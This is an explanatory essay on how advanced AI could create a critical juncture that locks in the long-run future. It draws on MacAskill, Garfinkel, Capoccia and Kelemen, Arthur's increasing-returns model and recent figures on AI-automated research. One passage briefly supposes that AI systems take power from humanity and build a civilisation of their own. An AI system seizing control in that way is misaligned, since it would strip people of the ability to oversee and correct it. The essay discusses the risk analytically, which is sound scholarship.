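# Critical junctures and lock-in: how advanced AI could shape the long-run future

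## What it would mean for AI to set the course of the long-run future

Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that decisions about who builds advanced artificial intelligence (AI), who controls it and what rules it enforces could settle some features of civilisation for as long as civilisation lasts. Such decisions would be unusual, because most of what people do now will almost certainly not change the world in predictable ways thousands of years from now. Laws lapse, companies fold, states break up, and a sceptic can reasonably expect the effects of any one decision to fade over time.

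The argument rests on path dependence. An outcome is path dependent if earlier events could have gone differently and led to a different outcome. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill compares civilisation to a ball rolling over hills and valleys. The ball changes speed and direction but eventually settles in a valley. MacAskill uses the image to argue that societies could also settle into a lasting state, even though they have changed constantly so far, and that what people do today could therefore matter for a long time. The image also illustrates path dependence, because a light push can determine which valley the ball ends up in if it comes while the ball is crossing a ridge, but not once the ball is at the bottom of a valley.

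A civilisation would need some reason to stop changing. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could provide one by weakening two obstacles that have so far prevented lasting control. The first is that people who wanted to control the future have died, failed to fix the values of the next generation, and left behind institutions that drifted from their wishes. The second is constant disruption from new technologies, rival states, rebellions and natural disasters. Whether AI would weaken these obstacles is a large part of what sceptics dispute.

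Most versions of the argument assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. A system that could do an accountant's job for ten times an accountant's salary would not qualify, and few employers would use it. AGI could take on work that has always needed human cooperation, including policing, administration and scientific research.

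AI research is itself one of those tasks, so AI could help cause an intelligence explosion, which is very fast AI progress that results when AI does the research that improves AI. Better systems do more of the research, which produces still better systems sooner. AI companies call this process recursive self-improvement, which Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes as AI models designing and building the next generation with little human intervention. Progress might not keep accelerating, because good ideas get harder to find and experiments need computer chips, which better research can't supply overnight. If it did, MacAskill expects that civilisation would develop many other technologies within years or decades, and could pass quite suddenly from a wide-open future to one whose course is clear.

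### Importance and leverage

A change can be very large without anyone being able to steer it. In his 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel examined an argument that many people find intuitive. The argument is that the future matters most, technology will make it very different, and AI will probably contribute more to that difference than almost any other technology, so working on AI is a good way to influence the future. Garfinkel largely accepted the premises but denied that the conclusion follows. Electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel all transformed the world, but it is hard to say what someone present at the start of any of them could have done to make a lasting and foreseeable improvement.

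Garfinkel's main example is an Englishman in 1780 who wants to help industrialisation go well, in a way that would still make a foreseeable difference today. It is not clear that he could have done very much. Industrialisation might have taken much the same course whatever he did, and even if he could have changed its course, he had little means of knowing which changes people would be glad of two centuries later. His situation was important, in that he was living through one of the largest changes in history, but he lacked leverage, the ability to change a lasting outcome in a foreseeable direction.

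The men who drafted the United States Constitution could have written a different document, and MacAskill points out that the liberal values they put into it have lasted, in modified but recognisable form, for over two centuries. If the United States were to lead the world into the age of AGI and build those values into its institutions, which is far from certain, the drafters would have steered the very long run in a direction they would have preferred. Garfinkel also mentions the Constitution, along with the outcome of the Second World War and the major religions, as a case that makes lasting influence seem possible, but adds that few such cases have lasted even hundreds of years. There are even fewer in which people at the time could have predicted what would turn out well. Garfinkel did not take this as a reason to ignore AI, because plausible routes to lasting influence existed, very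 few people were working on them, and no other cause offered much more certainty.

### Three conditions

A little arithmetic brings out what a claim of leverage requires. Suppose an action raises the probability of outcome A, at the expense of outcome B, by an amount Δp. Suppose that A would last T years before later events erased the difference, and that the best estimate of how much better A is than B, per year, is d. The expected effect of the action is then roughly

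Δp × T × d.

If any of these factors is close to zero, the other two must be enormous to compensate. Each factor corresponds to a condition that a claim about AI and the long-run future must meet.

*The outcome could go either way.* If prior conditions had settled the outcome, no action would shift the probabilities and Δp would be zero. Someone who thinks competition eventually forces every society towards the same institutions should expect a small Δp for almost any political decision, however dramatic it looks at the time.

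*The outcome lasts.* A one-percentage-point rise in the probability of an outcome that persists for 50 years is worth half a year of the difference between A and B. If the outcome persists for 10,000 years, the same rise is worth a century. An arrangement with a constant 1 per cent chance of being overturned each year lasts about 100 years on average. To average 10,000 years, its annual chance of being overturned would have to fall to 0.01 per cent, a level few human institutions have come near.

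*The direction is foreseeable.* If people have no idea whether A is better or worse than B, their best estimate of d is zero, even when the true difference is vast. The Englishman of 1780 has the most trouble with this condition.

Garfinkel puts much the same requirement informally: one must find something that could go either way and is likely to stick, in a foreseeably good or bad way. MacAskill calls the combination persistent path dependence, and counts an effect as persistent only if it lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan. The comparison is with human extinction, which many people regard as the only event whose effects clearly do not fade.

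MacAskill argues that people who work only on preventing catastrophe, on the grounds that improving the quality of the future requires too much foresight, are still judging some futures to be better than others. If AI systems took power from humanity, they would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of their own, so anyone who counts that as a loss for the long run has already judged one future civilisation to be worse than another. MacAskill sees no strong reason to allow that judgement but refuse to form any view on, say, whether a century dominated by the United States would lead somewhere better than one dominated by China. This is an argument for consistency, so it doesn't establish which of the two would be better, and a thorough sceptic could answer it by giving up both judgements.

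### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI systems at the end of 2026 fall short of AGI but already do a substantial part of AI research. They can solve some of the most difficult problems in mathematics, yet Epoch AI's page *Our latest work* reported in November that none of the six models it tried on its staff's tasks met the standard it sets for employees. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps, were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. That figure measures running time and is little guide to what the agents achieved. People still set the priorities, and OpenAI hopes to have an automated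 researcher by March 2028. Its follow-up report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October agents finished, without human help, 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a rise from 13 to 35 per cent. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, estimates that the company's model Claude "led" about 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a high-level instruction while people supervise, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude did none of the work with full autonomy.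 The estimate deserves some caution because Claude also supplied the ratings.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Estimates of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on the analysis, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic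 in October 2026* (2026). The speed-up came mainly from AI helping human researchers. According to a summary by the non-profit Globaia, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

People disagree about whether an intelligence explosion has begun. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) noted that Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic" acceleration as a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI, and judged that the company had probably crossed that threshold. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) argues that the doubling understates what has happened. AI assistance speeds up research work but does not directly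 add chips or data, and research has steep diminishing returns, so doubling overall progress requires research to go much more than twice as fast. Linch cites Cotra's estimate that it takes about a tenfold speedup, and thinks fourfold and then eightfold acceleration of progress may follow.

However, the diminishing returns in that argument count against its forecast. If a tenfold speed-up of research doubles progress, and this relation holds, a second doubling requires a hundredfold speed-up and a third requires a thousandfold speed-up. Better AI might speed up research that much, but the first doubling is weak evidence that it will.

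The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts the extrapolation for a different reason, which is that handing tasks to AI is far from automating a whole process, and further still from an intelligence explosion. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers, and the benefits to users remain unclear. Narayanan expects people to keep the work that is hard to specify as a task, and so to remain a bottleneck, which would also help them stay in control. Past experience makes that a reasonable default, but he grants that the software precedent is no guarantee and that a fully closed loop, in which AI improves AI without people, would be different.

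This dispute matters to the long-run question mostly because of timing. A faster pace would leave people less time to act, but it would not help them decide which outcomes to work toward. Even an intelligence explosion could leave people in the position of the Englishman of 1780, unless AI also makes some outcomes permanent and people can tell in advance which ones they would want.

### Four routes to a lasting outcome

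AI might set the course of the long-run future in four main ways. One company or country could turn a lead in AI into a decisive advantage, enough to overpower all its rivals combined, and then shape the world without competition. A government could have AI systems enforce its constitution, so that later generations could no longer change it. Competition over AI could help cause a war between great powers that permanently damages civilisation or lets the victor set the terms for everyone else. Or states could have a brief chance to agree on an international order for AI, perhaps with treaties that AI systems enforce, before one side no longer needs the other's consent. These routes can combine. For example, a war might produce a dominant power, which might then write a constitution for AI systems to enforce.

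## Critical junctures: periods when choices count more than usual

All four routes assume a period in which the outcome is still open, followed by a much longer one in which it is hard to change. Political scientists call the open period a critical juncture. The idea goes back to a 1967 study by Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan, who traced the party systems of Western Europe to a few decisive episodes in each country's past. Later scholars applied it to welfare states, labour unions, constitutional law and the end of the Cold War, often without defining it precisely. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines it more strictly, as a relatively short period in which people's choices are substantially more likely than usual to affect a particular outcome.

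"Relatively short" means short compared with the process the juncture starts. A decade could be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later, but hardly for one the following year. Absolute length matters too, because the longer a fluid period lasts, the more likely old constraints are to return or new ones to form. The raised probability is also relative to the periods before and after the juncture. Before it, economic conditions, established organisations and prevailing ideas leave decision-makers little room. Afterwards, their earlier choice limits them, because the institution it created tends to reinforce itself.

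A juncture is critical only for a particular outcome. A few years of upheaval might transform a country's party system but leave its courts unchanged, and a quiet year in national politics might be decisive for a single agency.

A few powerful people usually make the choices that count during a critical juncture. The economist Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and nobody has decided which side of the road to use. Small accidents, such as a dog running into the road, push slightly more drivers to one side, and the rest follow. Capoccia and Kelemen think such accidents seldom decide political outcomes. In Europe, by contrast, Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it across much of the continent.

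### Measuring how critical a juncture is

Capoccia and Kelemen judge a juncture by two quantities. The probability jump is the rise in the outcome's probability, and it counts for more if the outcome ends up close to certain. Temporal leverage is the duration of the juncture's effects divided by the duration of the juncture itself. One way to combine them, they suggest, is

score = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − ln p₁) × ln(T / t).

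Here p₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, p₁ is its probability when the juncture ends, and t is the length of the juncture. Formally, T is the time from the end of the juncture to the outcome, but in one of their examples they use how long the resulting regime lasted.

Suppose that a three-year crisis raises the chance that a country adopts some institution from 30 to 90 per cent, and that the institution then lasts 75 years. Dividing the 0.6 rise in probability by 1 − ln 0.9, about 1.11, gives 0.54. The legacy is 25 times as long as the juncture, so multiplying 0.54 by the natural logarithm of 25, about 3.2, gives a score of roughly 1.75. If the chance had risen from 10 to 70 per cent, an equal increase, the score would have been only 1.4, because the crisis would have left more of the outcome to later events.

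The logarithm keeps very old events from always scoring highest just because they are old. It also makes the score a poor measure of the stakes. If the institution in the example lasted 750 years, the score would rise from 1.75 to 3.0, but the expected effect of helping to bring it about (Δp × T × d) would be ten times as large. The score is better suited to comparing rival explanations of something that has already happened. A decision that raised an outcome's probability from 10 to 60 per cent years in advance can matter more than one that raised it from 90 to 95 per cent on the last day, although the second looks more dramatic. Capoccia and Kelemen do not expect historians to calculate scores, since nobody can assign exact probabilities to past events.

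January 1933 scores high on both quantities. According to the historian Henry Ashby Turner, whose account Capoccia and Kelemen use, Germany could no longer have returned to full democracy that month, but it could still have ended up with a military regime instead of a Nazi one. The army could control public order, many of its officers were hostile to Hitler, and the Nazi party was losing votes. Turner identifies about a dozen people whose decisions mattered, and concludes from the documents that they were free to decide otherwise. One month of decisions led to a regime that lasted twelve years, about 144 times as long.

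### Permissive and productive conditions

*What is a Critical Juncture?* (Soifer, 2009) distinguishes two kinds of cause for a probability jump. Permissive conditions loosen the usual constraints on what people can do or what chance can change. While those constraints are loose, productive conditions send different countries in different directions. Without productive conditions, the opportunity for a new arrangement passes, and if the constraints hold, even a strong push for change will most likely produce slow change or none.

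The Black Death is a standard example, which Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe in *Why Nations Fail*. As Nagar and Eaves (2026) summarise it in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, the plague killed 30 to 50 per cent of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, and wages rose because workers were scarce. Lords in Eastern Europe used their power to hold wages down, and serfdom there grew stronger. In Western Europe, workers gained power, feudalism weakened, and a modern economy became possible.

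The shortage of workers was the permissive condition. A lord could no longer dictate terms so easily to peasants who might get a better offer on the next estate. The productive condition was a fairly small difference in how much power the lords had to begin with. Lords in both regions wanted much the same terms, but those in the East were better able to impose them. In the West, England passed the Statute of Labourers in 1351 to hold wages at their level before the plague, but could not do so for long.

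This makes the Black Death an awkward fit for Capoccia and Kelemen's definition. If the lords' existing power determined the outcome, the plague had enormous effects without making anyone's choices matter much. The juncture also may not have been short, since eastern serfdom took its harsher form mostly in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, long after the first wave of plague. If the outcome stayed open for 150 years and then lasted for 300, the juncture's temporal leverage was only 2. The Black Death is better evidence that a shock can magnify small differences between societies than that a few people can steer a society during a shock.

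### Near misses, inevitable changes and hindsight

Some crises bring no lasting change. The historian G. M. Trevelyan called the revolutions of 1848 "the turning point at which modern history failed to turn". *Experiments about Institutions* (Callen, Weigel and Yuchtman, 2023) gives more recent examples. During the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, some members of the Chinese Communist Party considered a compromise, but the hardliners won. Egyptians drove Hosni Mubarak from office in 2011, but the military soon regained control.

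Capoccia and Kelemen call such cases near misses and count them as critical junctures, because change was possible even though it did not happen. This is why p₀ in their formula is the lowest probability during the juncture, not just the probability beforehand. Suppose that a ruling party's chance of keeping its monopoly on power falls from 95 to 60 per cent during a crisis and then recovers to 98. The chance ends only 3 points higher than it was before the crisis, but the party's decisions during the crisis raised it by 38 points. Studying only the crises that ended in change also gives a distorted idea of what causes change, since the same causes may have been present in crises that ended without it.

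Without a strict test, any episode of unrest could qualify as a near miss. Capoccia and Kelemen therefore ask for evidence that the people in charge had an alternative, considered it and only narrowly rejected it. Archives often contain as much about the options leaders rejected as about the ones they chose.

Other scholars reserve the term for large changes that leave a legacy. Collier and Munck (2022), in the *Introduction* to their book on the subject, present a template with five steps: the conditions beforehand, a social division or shock, the juncture itself, an aftermath in which opponents contest the change, and the legacy. The size of the shock does not reliably predict the size of the legacy. One chapter compares the protest movements of the late 1960s and finds that the most explosive, in France, left few traces because a conservative reaction reversed most of what it had achieved.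 The movements in Italy and the United States were less explosive but changed politics for longer. People living through a crisis, unlike historians, cannot wait to see whether a legacy appears, so the definition that includes near misses is more useful to them.

A period of important change is also not a critical juncture if the change would have come anyway. In 1963 and 1964 the European Court of Justice ruled that European law gives individuals rights they can use in national courts, and that it overrides conflicting national law. The European Union's legal system could not have developed without these principles, but Capoccia and Kelemen doubt that those two years were critical. The Court had a lasting interest in extending European law and a steady supply of cases that let it do so, so if it had not established the principles then, it might well have done so later. They make a similar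 point about tipping points, at which pressure that has long been building passes a threshold. The change may be sudden, but if its probability had been rising steadily for decades, there was no short period in which decisions mattered much more than before.

People recognise some critical junctures only in retrospect, which creates a different problem. Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, which took effect in 1958, let national courts ask the European Court to interpret European law. A low-level German customs official had suggested the procedure, and the governments that signed the treaty did not foresee its effects. National judges found it useful in their own disputes, litigants used it to challenge domestic policies, and the resulting cases allowed the Court to build European law into something close to a constitution. Capoccia and Kelemen consider this a clear critical juncture. Yet nobody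 involved had the kind of leverage that matters for the long-run argument, because nobody could have foreseen which way the choice would push. A critical juncture therefore meets the first two conditions for leverage, that the outcome could go either way and that it lasts, but may not meet the third, that people can foresee its direction.

People disagree about whether a juncture can be recognised at the time. On 11 September 2001, the political scientist Sidney Tarrow told a colleague that the world had changed that day. In *The World Changed Today!*, Tarrow (2017) argues that he had no way of knowing this. Many of the changes came through small legal extensions that were hard to notice. For example, the government's right to withhold state secrets in court spread into disputes over contracts, patents and employment, where private contractors used it to protect themselves.

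Callen and colleagues are more optimistic, and propose looking for deep uncertainty about future institutions. If a country could plausibly end up with several different systems of government, its citizens should disagree about which one they will get, and many should feel unsure. They tested this with surveys from Afghanistan during the war between the Taliban and the Afghan Republic, and found that people's expectations of the country's political future varied widely and changed with the news. In a later paper, *Detecting Critical Junctures as They Unfold* (2026), Callen, Levy and colleagues trained a language model to find the same kind of uncertainty in newspaper articles and applied it to the archive of the *Times* of London. Their index gave earlier warning of the First World War than established measures of risk. It also puts present uncertainty about institutions in the United States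 and Britain as high as in the early 1940s. The archive they describe ends in 2019, so if that reading comes from it, AI is very unlikely to be the reason.

These positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because Tarrow is mostly concerned with the legacy of a juncture, which takes years to appear, while Callen and colleagues are trying to detect its opening. They can still miss an opening, however. Article 177, for example, would not have shown up in a survey or a newspaper, because hardly anyone thought it important enough to be uncertain about.

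### How much has to be contingent

In one sense, an event is contingent if it could have gone differently given the same prior conditions. *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences* distinguishes eight meanings of the word, which helps explain why scholars disagree about how much contingency a critical juncture needs.

Capoccia and Kelemen treat contingency as the central feature of critical junctures. In the handbook chapter *Critical Junctures*, Capoccia explains that earlier conditions limit the options but leave people real choices within those limits, so contingency does not mean that events are random or that anything can happen. One of the chapter's examples is Britain's Reform Act of 1832, which extended the vote. Since the middle of the eighteenth century, demand for parliamentary reform had risen in hard times and fallen in good ones without producing reform. On this account,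 reform came when it did because of decisions by a small number of politicians, including Robert Peel and the Duke of Wellington. Social conditions alone cannot easily explain why it did not come in the earlier decades.

Collier and Munck prefer to leave contingency out of the definition. They think some junctures leave a lot of room for choice and others very little, and that researchers should find out which is true in each case. Under their definition, the Black Death can count as a critical juncture even if the lords' existing power fully determined the outcome.

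García-Montoya and Mahoney set a stricter test in *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* (2019), which requires a critical event to be both contingent and causally important. They measure contingency by imagining the ways history could have gone and asking in what share of them the event does not happen. To be causally important, the event must come well over halfway to being either necessary or sufficient for the outcome, and must score clearly above zero on both. The European Court's rulings would not qualify because they were not contingent enough, and neither would a surprising event that made little difference. They also argue that an inevitable event cannot be the main cause of an outcome that was itself open. The reason is easiest to see for sufficient causes, because if the event was bound to happen and nearly guaranteed the outcome, the outcome was nearly inevitable too.

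All of this assumes that a single past event can have had a probability other than one or zero. Some case-study specialists deny this because the event either happened or didn't. Dunning (2017), in *Contingency and Determinism in Research on Critical Junctures*, calls their view the "inevitability framework" and considers it unsuitable for research on critical junctures. A commander whose risky mission succeeded still has good reason to ask how likely it was to fail. Dunning is surely right, and anyone who disagrees must also give up the idea of a near miss.

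Dunning also warns against assuming that everything after a juncture is fixed, drawing on the sociologist Stanley Lieberson's argument that each step along a path carries some chance of leaving it. In Dunning's illustration, a country with an 80 per cent chance of staying on its path at each of three independent steps has only about a 51 per cent chance (0.8³) of staying on it throughout. At 70 per cent per step, the chance is 34 per cent. The odds may not fall this way in a self-reinforcing process, since each step can make leaving at the next less likely, but anyone claiming that a juncture had lasting effects needs to show that such a process was operating.

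How much contingency a definition of "critical juncture" should require depends on its purpose. A historian can explain why Eastern and Western Europe diverged without assuming much contingency. Asking whether decisions about AI could change the long-run future requires more, because decisions can only change an outcome that isn't already settled.

### What would show that AI had opened a juncture

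Nagar and Eaves write that AI will certainly present a critical juncture, and give four reasons to expect institutions around the world to diverge. AI affects sectors differently, and it changes faster than the law. Access to it is very unequal, with the United States and China holding over 80 per cent of the computing performance of the world's AI supercomputers. Governments also disagree about what kind of technology it is. The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for AI, for instance, while Britain set up an institute to test AI systems for dangers. Nagar and Eaves expect more divergence the faster AI improves and the more concentrated it is.

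These are good reasons to expect countries to respond differently, but they don't justify "certainly", because a later government can quickly abolish a ministry or an institute. To establish a critical juncture, one would have to name the institution, show that choices about it matter more now than before, and explain why the result would last. If AGI will arrive whatever anyone does, its arrival alone cannot explain why the world ends up with one lasting order and not another. The explanation would also have to include something contingent, such as who built it first or what law they were under.

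The most important permissive condition would be that those in power need less cooperation from other people. Rulers today depend on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse, and AGI could remove that constraint. This would weaken ordinary workers, whereas the plague strengthened them by making labour scarce. Fast technical change could also loosen constraints by creating situations that existing laws do not cover or upsetting the balance of power between states.

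Productive conditions would then determine the direction of change. Suppose that two countries acquire equally capable AI systems for policing, but only one has courts that can stop the government from using them against its opponents. This modest difference in judicial independence mattered less while police officers could refuse orders, but it might now decide what kind of regime each country has. Internationally, the outcome could similarly depend on who controls the most capable systems and whether rival states have already agreed on limits.

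By this standard the evidence of late 2026 is incomplete. AI does a growing share of the work inside the companies that build it, but people still supervise that work, and governments still need large numbers of willing people to collect taxes and keep order. If a government used AI to keep its police and tax offices running through a mass strike, that would be much stronger evidence that the constraint had loosened. A wide spread in informed people's forecasts about who will control advanced AI would be another, weaker sign, because people can be very uncertain about an outcome that is already settled. Records of close decisions between incompatible plans would help to rule out the possibility that the outcome was already settled.

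A critical juncture has closed if forecasts have narrowed again and reversal has become much harder. The clearest sign would be a failed attempt at reversal by people who would earlier have had enough support to succeed. For example, a parliamentary majority might vote to remove an AI system from the police force and find that the force can no longer operate without it. A period of calm would be much weaker evidence, because the old constraints might have returned or nobody might yet have tried to change anything.

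Comparing countries could show whether the choices mattered. Capoccia and Kelemen point out that what did not happen in one country may have happened in another. If similar countries adopted different rules for AI in policing and still differed 30 years later, their choices probably had lasting effects, but probably not if they all ended up with the same arrangement. Such comparisons are less reliable because countries also learn from one another. For an outcome that covers the whole world, such as the dominance of a single power, there is no second case to compare, so the judgement has to rest on how close people came to choosing something else.

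## Increasing returns and feedback: how small early leads grow

A choice made during a critical juncture lasts only if something keeps it in place. Often this is positive feedback, in which each step along a path makes another step in the same direction more likely. The simplest model of positive feedback is the Pólya urn, a game of chance that Pierson (2000) used to explain the idea to political scientists in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*.

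An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats. The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of red on the second draw rises to 2/3. The chance that the urn holds three red balls and one black after two draws is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Three black and one red is just as likely, which leaves a 1/3 chance of two of each. Every possible mix remains equally likely however many draws follow. After 98 draws, the urn holds 100 balls and is as likely to contain 1 red ball as 50 or 99.

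At the start, nobody can predict the final share of red balls, but the share soon settles. The first draw moves it from 50 per cent to either 67 or 33 per cent, while in an urn of 1,000 balls a single draw can move it by at most a tenth of a percentage point. If 70 of the first 100 balls are red, the final share has about a 95 per cent chance of falling between 61 and 79 per cent. If 700 of the first 1,000 are red, that range narrows to 67–73 per cent.

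Influence over the outcome shrinks just as quickly. Choosing the colour of the first draw would raise that colour's chance of ending up in the majority from 50 to 75 per cent. If the urn held 50 balls of each colour, choosing the next draw would raise the chance only to 54 per cent. Δp, the effect of an action, therefore falls from 25 percentage points to 4.

The urn is a special case in which red's share can settle anywhere, because the chance of drawing red exactly equals red's share of the balls. If the feedback were stronger, so that a colour with 60 per cent of the balls had a 70 per cent chance of being drawn next, the leading colour's share would tend to grow until it had almost the whole urn. Many social processes are probably closer to this version, with only a few stable outcomes.

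### Two technologies competing for one market

Arthur (1983) gave an economic explanation for the feedback in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Economists resisted the idea, and according to IIASA, the Austrian research institute where he wrote the paper, it took him six years and 14 rewrites to publish it. The 1989 version became the standard model.

Suppose buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and getting the one they prefer is worth $35 to them. Each existing user of a technology also adds $10 to its value for the next buyer. While neither technology is far ahead, buyers choose the one they naturally prefer. But once A leads by four users, its lead is worth $40, and even a buyer who prefers B does better by choosing A. Every later buyer then chooses A too, so its lead keeps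 growing.

| A's lead in users | Value of the lead | Choice of the next buyer who prefers B | Chance that A wins in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | B | 50% |
| 1 | $10 | B | 62.5% |
| 2 | $20 | B | 75% |
| 3 | $30 | B | 87.5% |
| 4 | $40 | A | 100% |

With these numbers, the market tips after 16 buyers on average. Without the $10 effect, it would never tip. Buyers would keep following their own tastes, chance differences in who came first would average out, and each technology would end up with about half the market.

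Reversing the outcome soon becomes expensive. A subsidy of just over $5 is enough to win back a buyer who prefers B when A leads by four users, but it takes more than $965 when A leads by 100.

The winner may also be the worse technology. Suppose that each user of B adds $15 to its value, while each user of A still adds only $10. If the first four buyers all prefer A, which has a 1 in 16 chance, A is $40 ahead and every later buyer will choose it. Once A has 100 users, its network is worth $1,000 to the next buyer, whereas B's would have been worth $1,500 with the same number of users.

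Arthur traced increasing returns to four causes. High set-up costs favour making more of the same product, because the cost per unit falls. People also learn by using a technology and find ways to improve it. Coordination matters when a choice is more useful if others make it too. *Path Dependence*, a survey on the economic history site EH.net, gives the example of a railway, which benefits more from a track gauge when more connecting lines use it. Finally, expectations can be self-fulfilling, because people avoid a product they expect to fail. AI that speeds up AI research would be a further cause, because the leader's product would help extend its lead.

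The basic model leaves out owners of A or B, who could fight for an early lead. Real companies do fight for one. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* page quotes Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, saying that Sun launched the Java programming language "based on Arthur's ideas". If B would be worth more in the long run, its owner could sell it at a loss to the first few buyers and recover the money later. The main dispute about increasing returns centres on how often this happens.

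### The QWERTY dispute

In 1985 the economic historian Paul David made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of an early lead that lasted. Typewriter makers adopted the QWERTY layout in the 1870s, when neighbouring type bars tended to jam. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, which gave offices more reason to keep buying them. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments in which the Dvorak layout's extra speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days, yet hardly anyone switched.

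In 1990, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that the evidence for the Dvorak keyboard was weak. Dvorak stood to gain financially from his keyboard and appears to have been involved in the Navy's tests of it. In a 1956 government study, ten typists who switched to Dvorak needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. After that, they improved more slowly than a group who got extra practice on QWERTY. QWERTY had also beaten several rival layouts in open competition. IIASA's account of Arthur's work also gives the example of video recorders, where VHS beat Beta, a technologically better rival. Liebowitz and Margolis attributed VHS's success to its longer recording time, which buyers cared about.

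The ten-day figure is also hard to believe because, if it were right, any large employer could have retrained its typists and profited from it by the third week, without waiting for anyone else to switch. Few typists would have taken their new skill to another firm that quickly.

In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence by how much had gone wrong. First-degree path dependence does no harm. For example, a country may drive on the left because of a chance event long ago and lose nothing by it. Second-degree path dependence leads to an outcome that people regret but could not have foreseen. A city might grow up around a harbour that later fills with silt. Another site would have been better, but moving the city now would cost more than it was worth. Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error. People chose the worse option even though they could have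 known that a better one existed, and choosing it would have been worthwhile.

Only third-degree path dependence is inefficient by this standard, because comparing an outcome with options nobody could have recognised or afforded makes little sense. Liebowitz and Margolis expect it to be rare in markets, because anyone who can see that a better technology is losing has a chance to profit by backing it. Patents and investors make that easier.

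Pierson accepts avoidable error as the right test for policy, but not for history. A historian explaining why the city stands where it does needs to know about the harbour, whether or not the founders made an avoidable error. He also doubts that markets correct errors as much as Liebowitz and Margolis suppose. When firms cluster in one region, for instance, much of the benefit of each firm's presence goes to the firms nearby, so no single investor has enough reason to start a better cluster elsewhere.

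The stricter test is the right one for the long-run argument about AI. The founders of the harbour city could not foresee which option was better, so they had no more leverage than Garfinkel's Englishman of 1780. The keyboard dispute weakens the claim that people often get stuck with something they could have known was worse. It matters less for the claim that early leads persist, which Arthur's model supports whichever layout is faster.

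### Why politics may be stickier than markets

Pierson argues that increasing returns are at least as common in politics as in markets, and harder to reverse. One reason is that political action is mostly collective. The benefit of joining a party or a revolt depends on how many others join, and finishing second may bring nothing, as it did for the Mensheviks in 1917. People therefore tend to back whichever side they expect to win, and an organisation that survives its difficult first years can last a long time.

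The political scientist Theda Skocpol tracked 58 voluntary associations that had each at some point enrolled at least 1 per cent of Americans, or half that share for groups open to one sex. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 10 were still that large at the end of the twentieth century, a loss of roughly 1.4 per cent a year over about a century. At that rate, an association would have about one chance in a million of staying that large for 1,000 years, and Skocpol's list includes only groups that had already succeeded. Ordinary increasing returns can explain why an organisation outlives its founders, but it would need something much stronger to shape the very long run.

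Political institutions also bind people who dislike them, because citizens can't opt out of a law as easily as employees can leave a bad boss. People build careers, skills and loyalties around the existing rules. The economist Douglass North observed that if institutions reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates. Each of these investments makes the rules harder to replace.

Power adds a kind of feedback that Arthur's account of technology does not include, because whoever wins can change the rules. A party with a narrow majority might redraw electoral districts, which gives it a larger majority and more freedom to redraw them again. Its opponents may eventually stop trying, and an outsider could mistake the absence of open conflict for consent. Of Pierson's reasons, this one applies most directly to a company or government with an early lead in AI, since it could use that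 lead to influence the rules meant to contain it.

Mistakes are also harder to see in politics. A firm that makes a bad product loses sales, but a government can follow a bad policy for years before anyone can show that the policy caused the harm. People notice evidence that fits what they already believe and overlook the rest, so their political outlooks reinforce themselves too.

Even those who see the mistake may have little reason to correct it. The drawbacks of changing course come early, and the benefits often arrive after the next election. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, declined to deal with the long-term finances of the US pension system because he did not want to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Institutions are also often designed to make change harder. Politicians who expect to lose power may design an agency that their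 successors cannot control, even if that means giving up control themselves.

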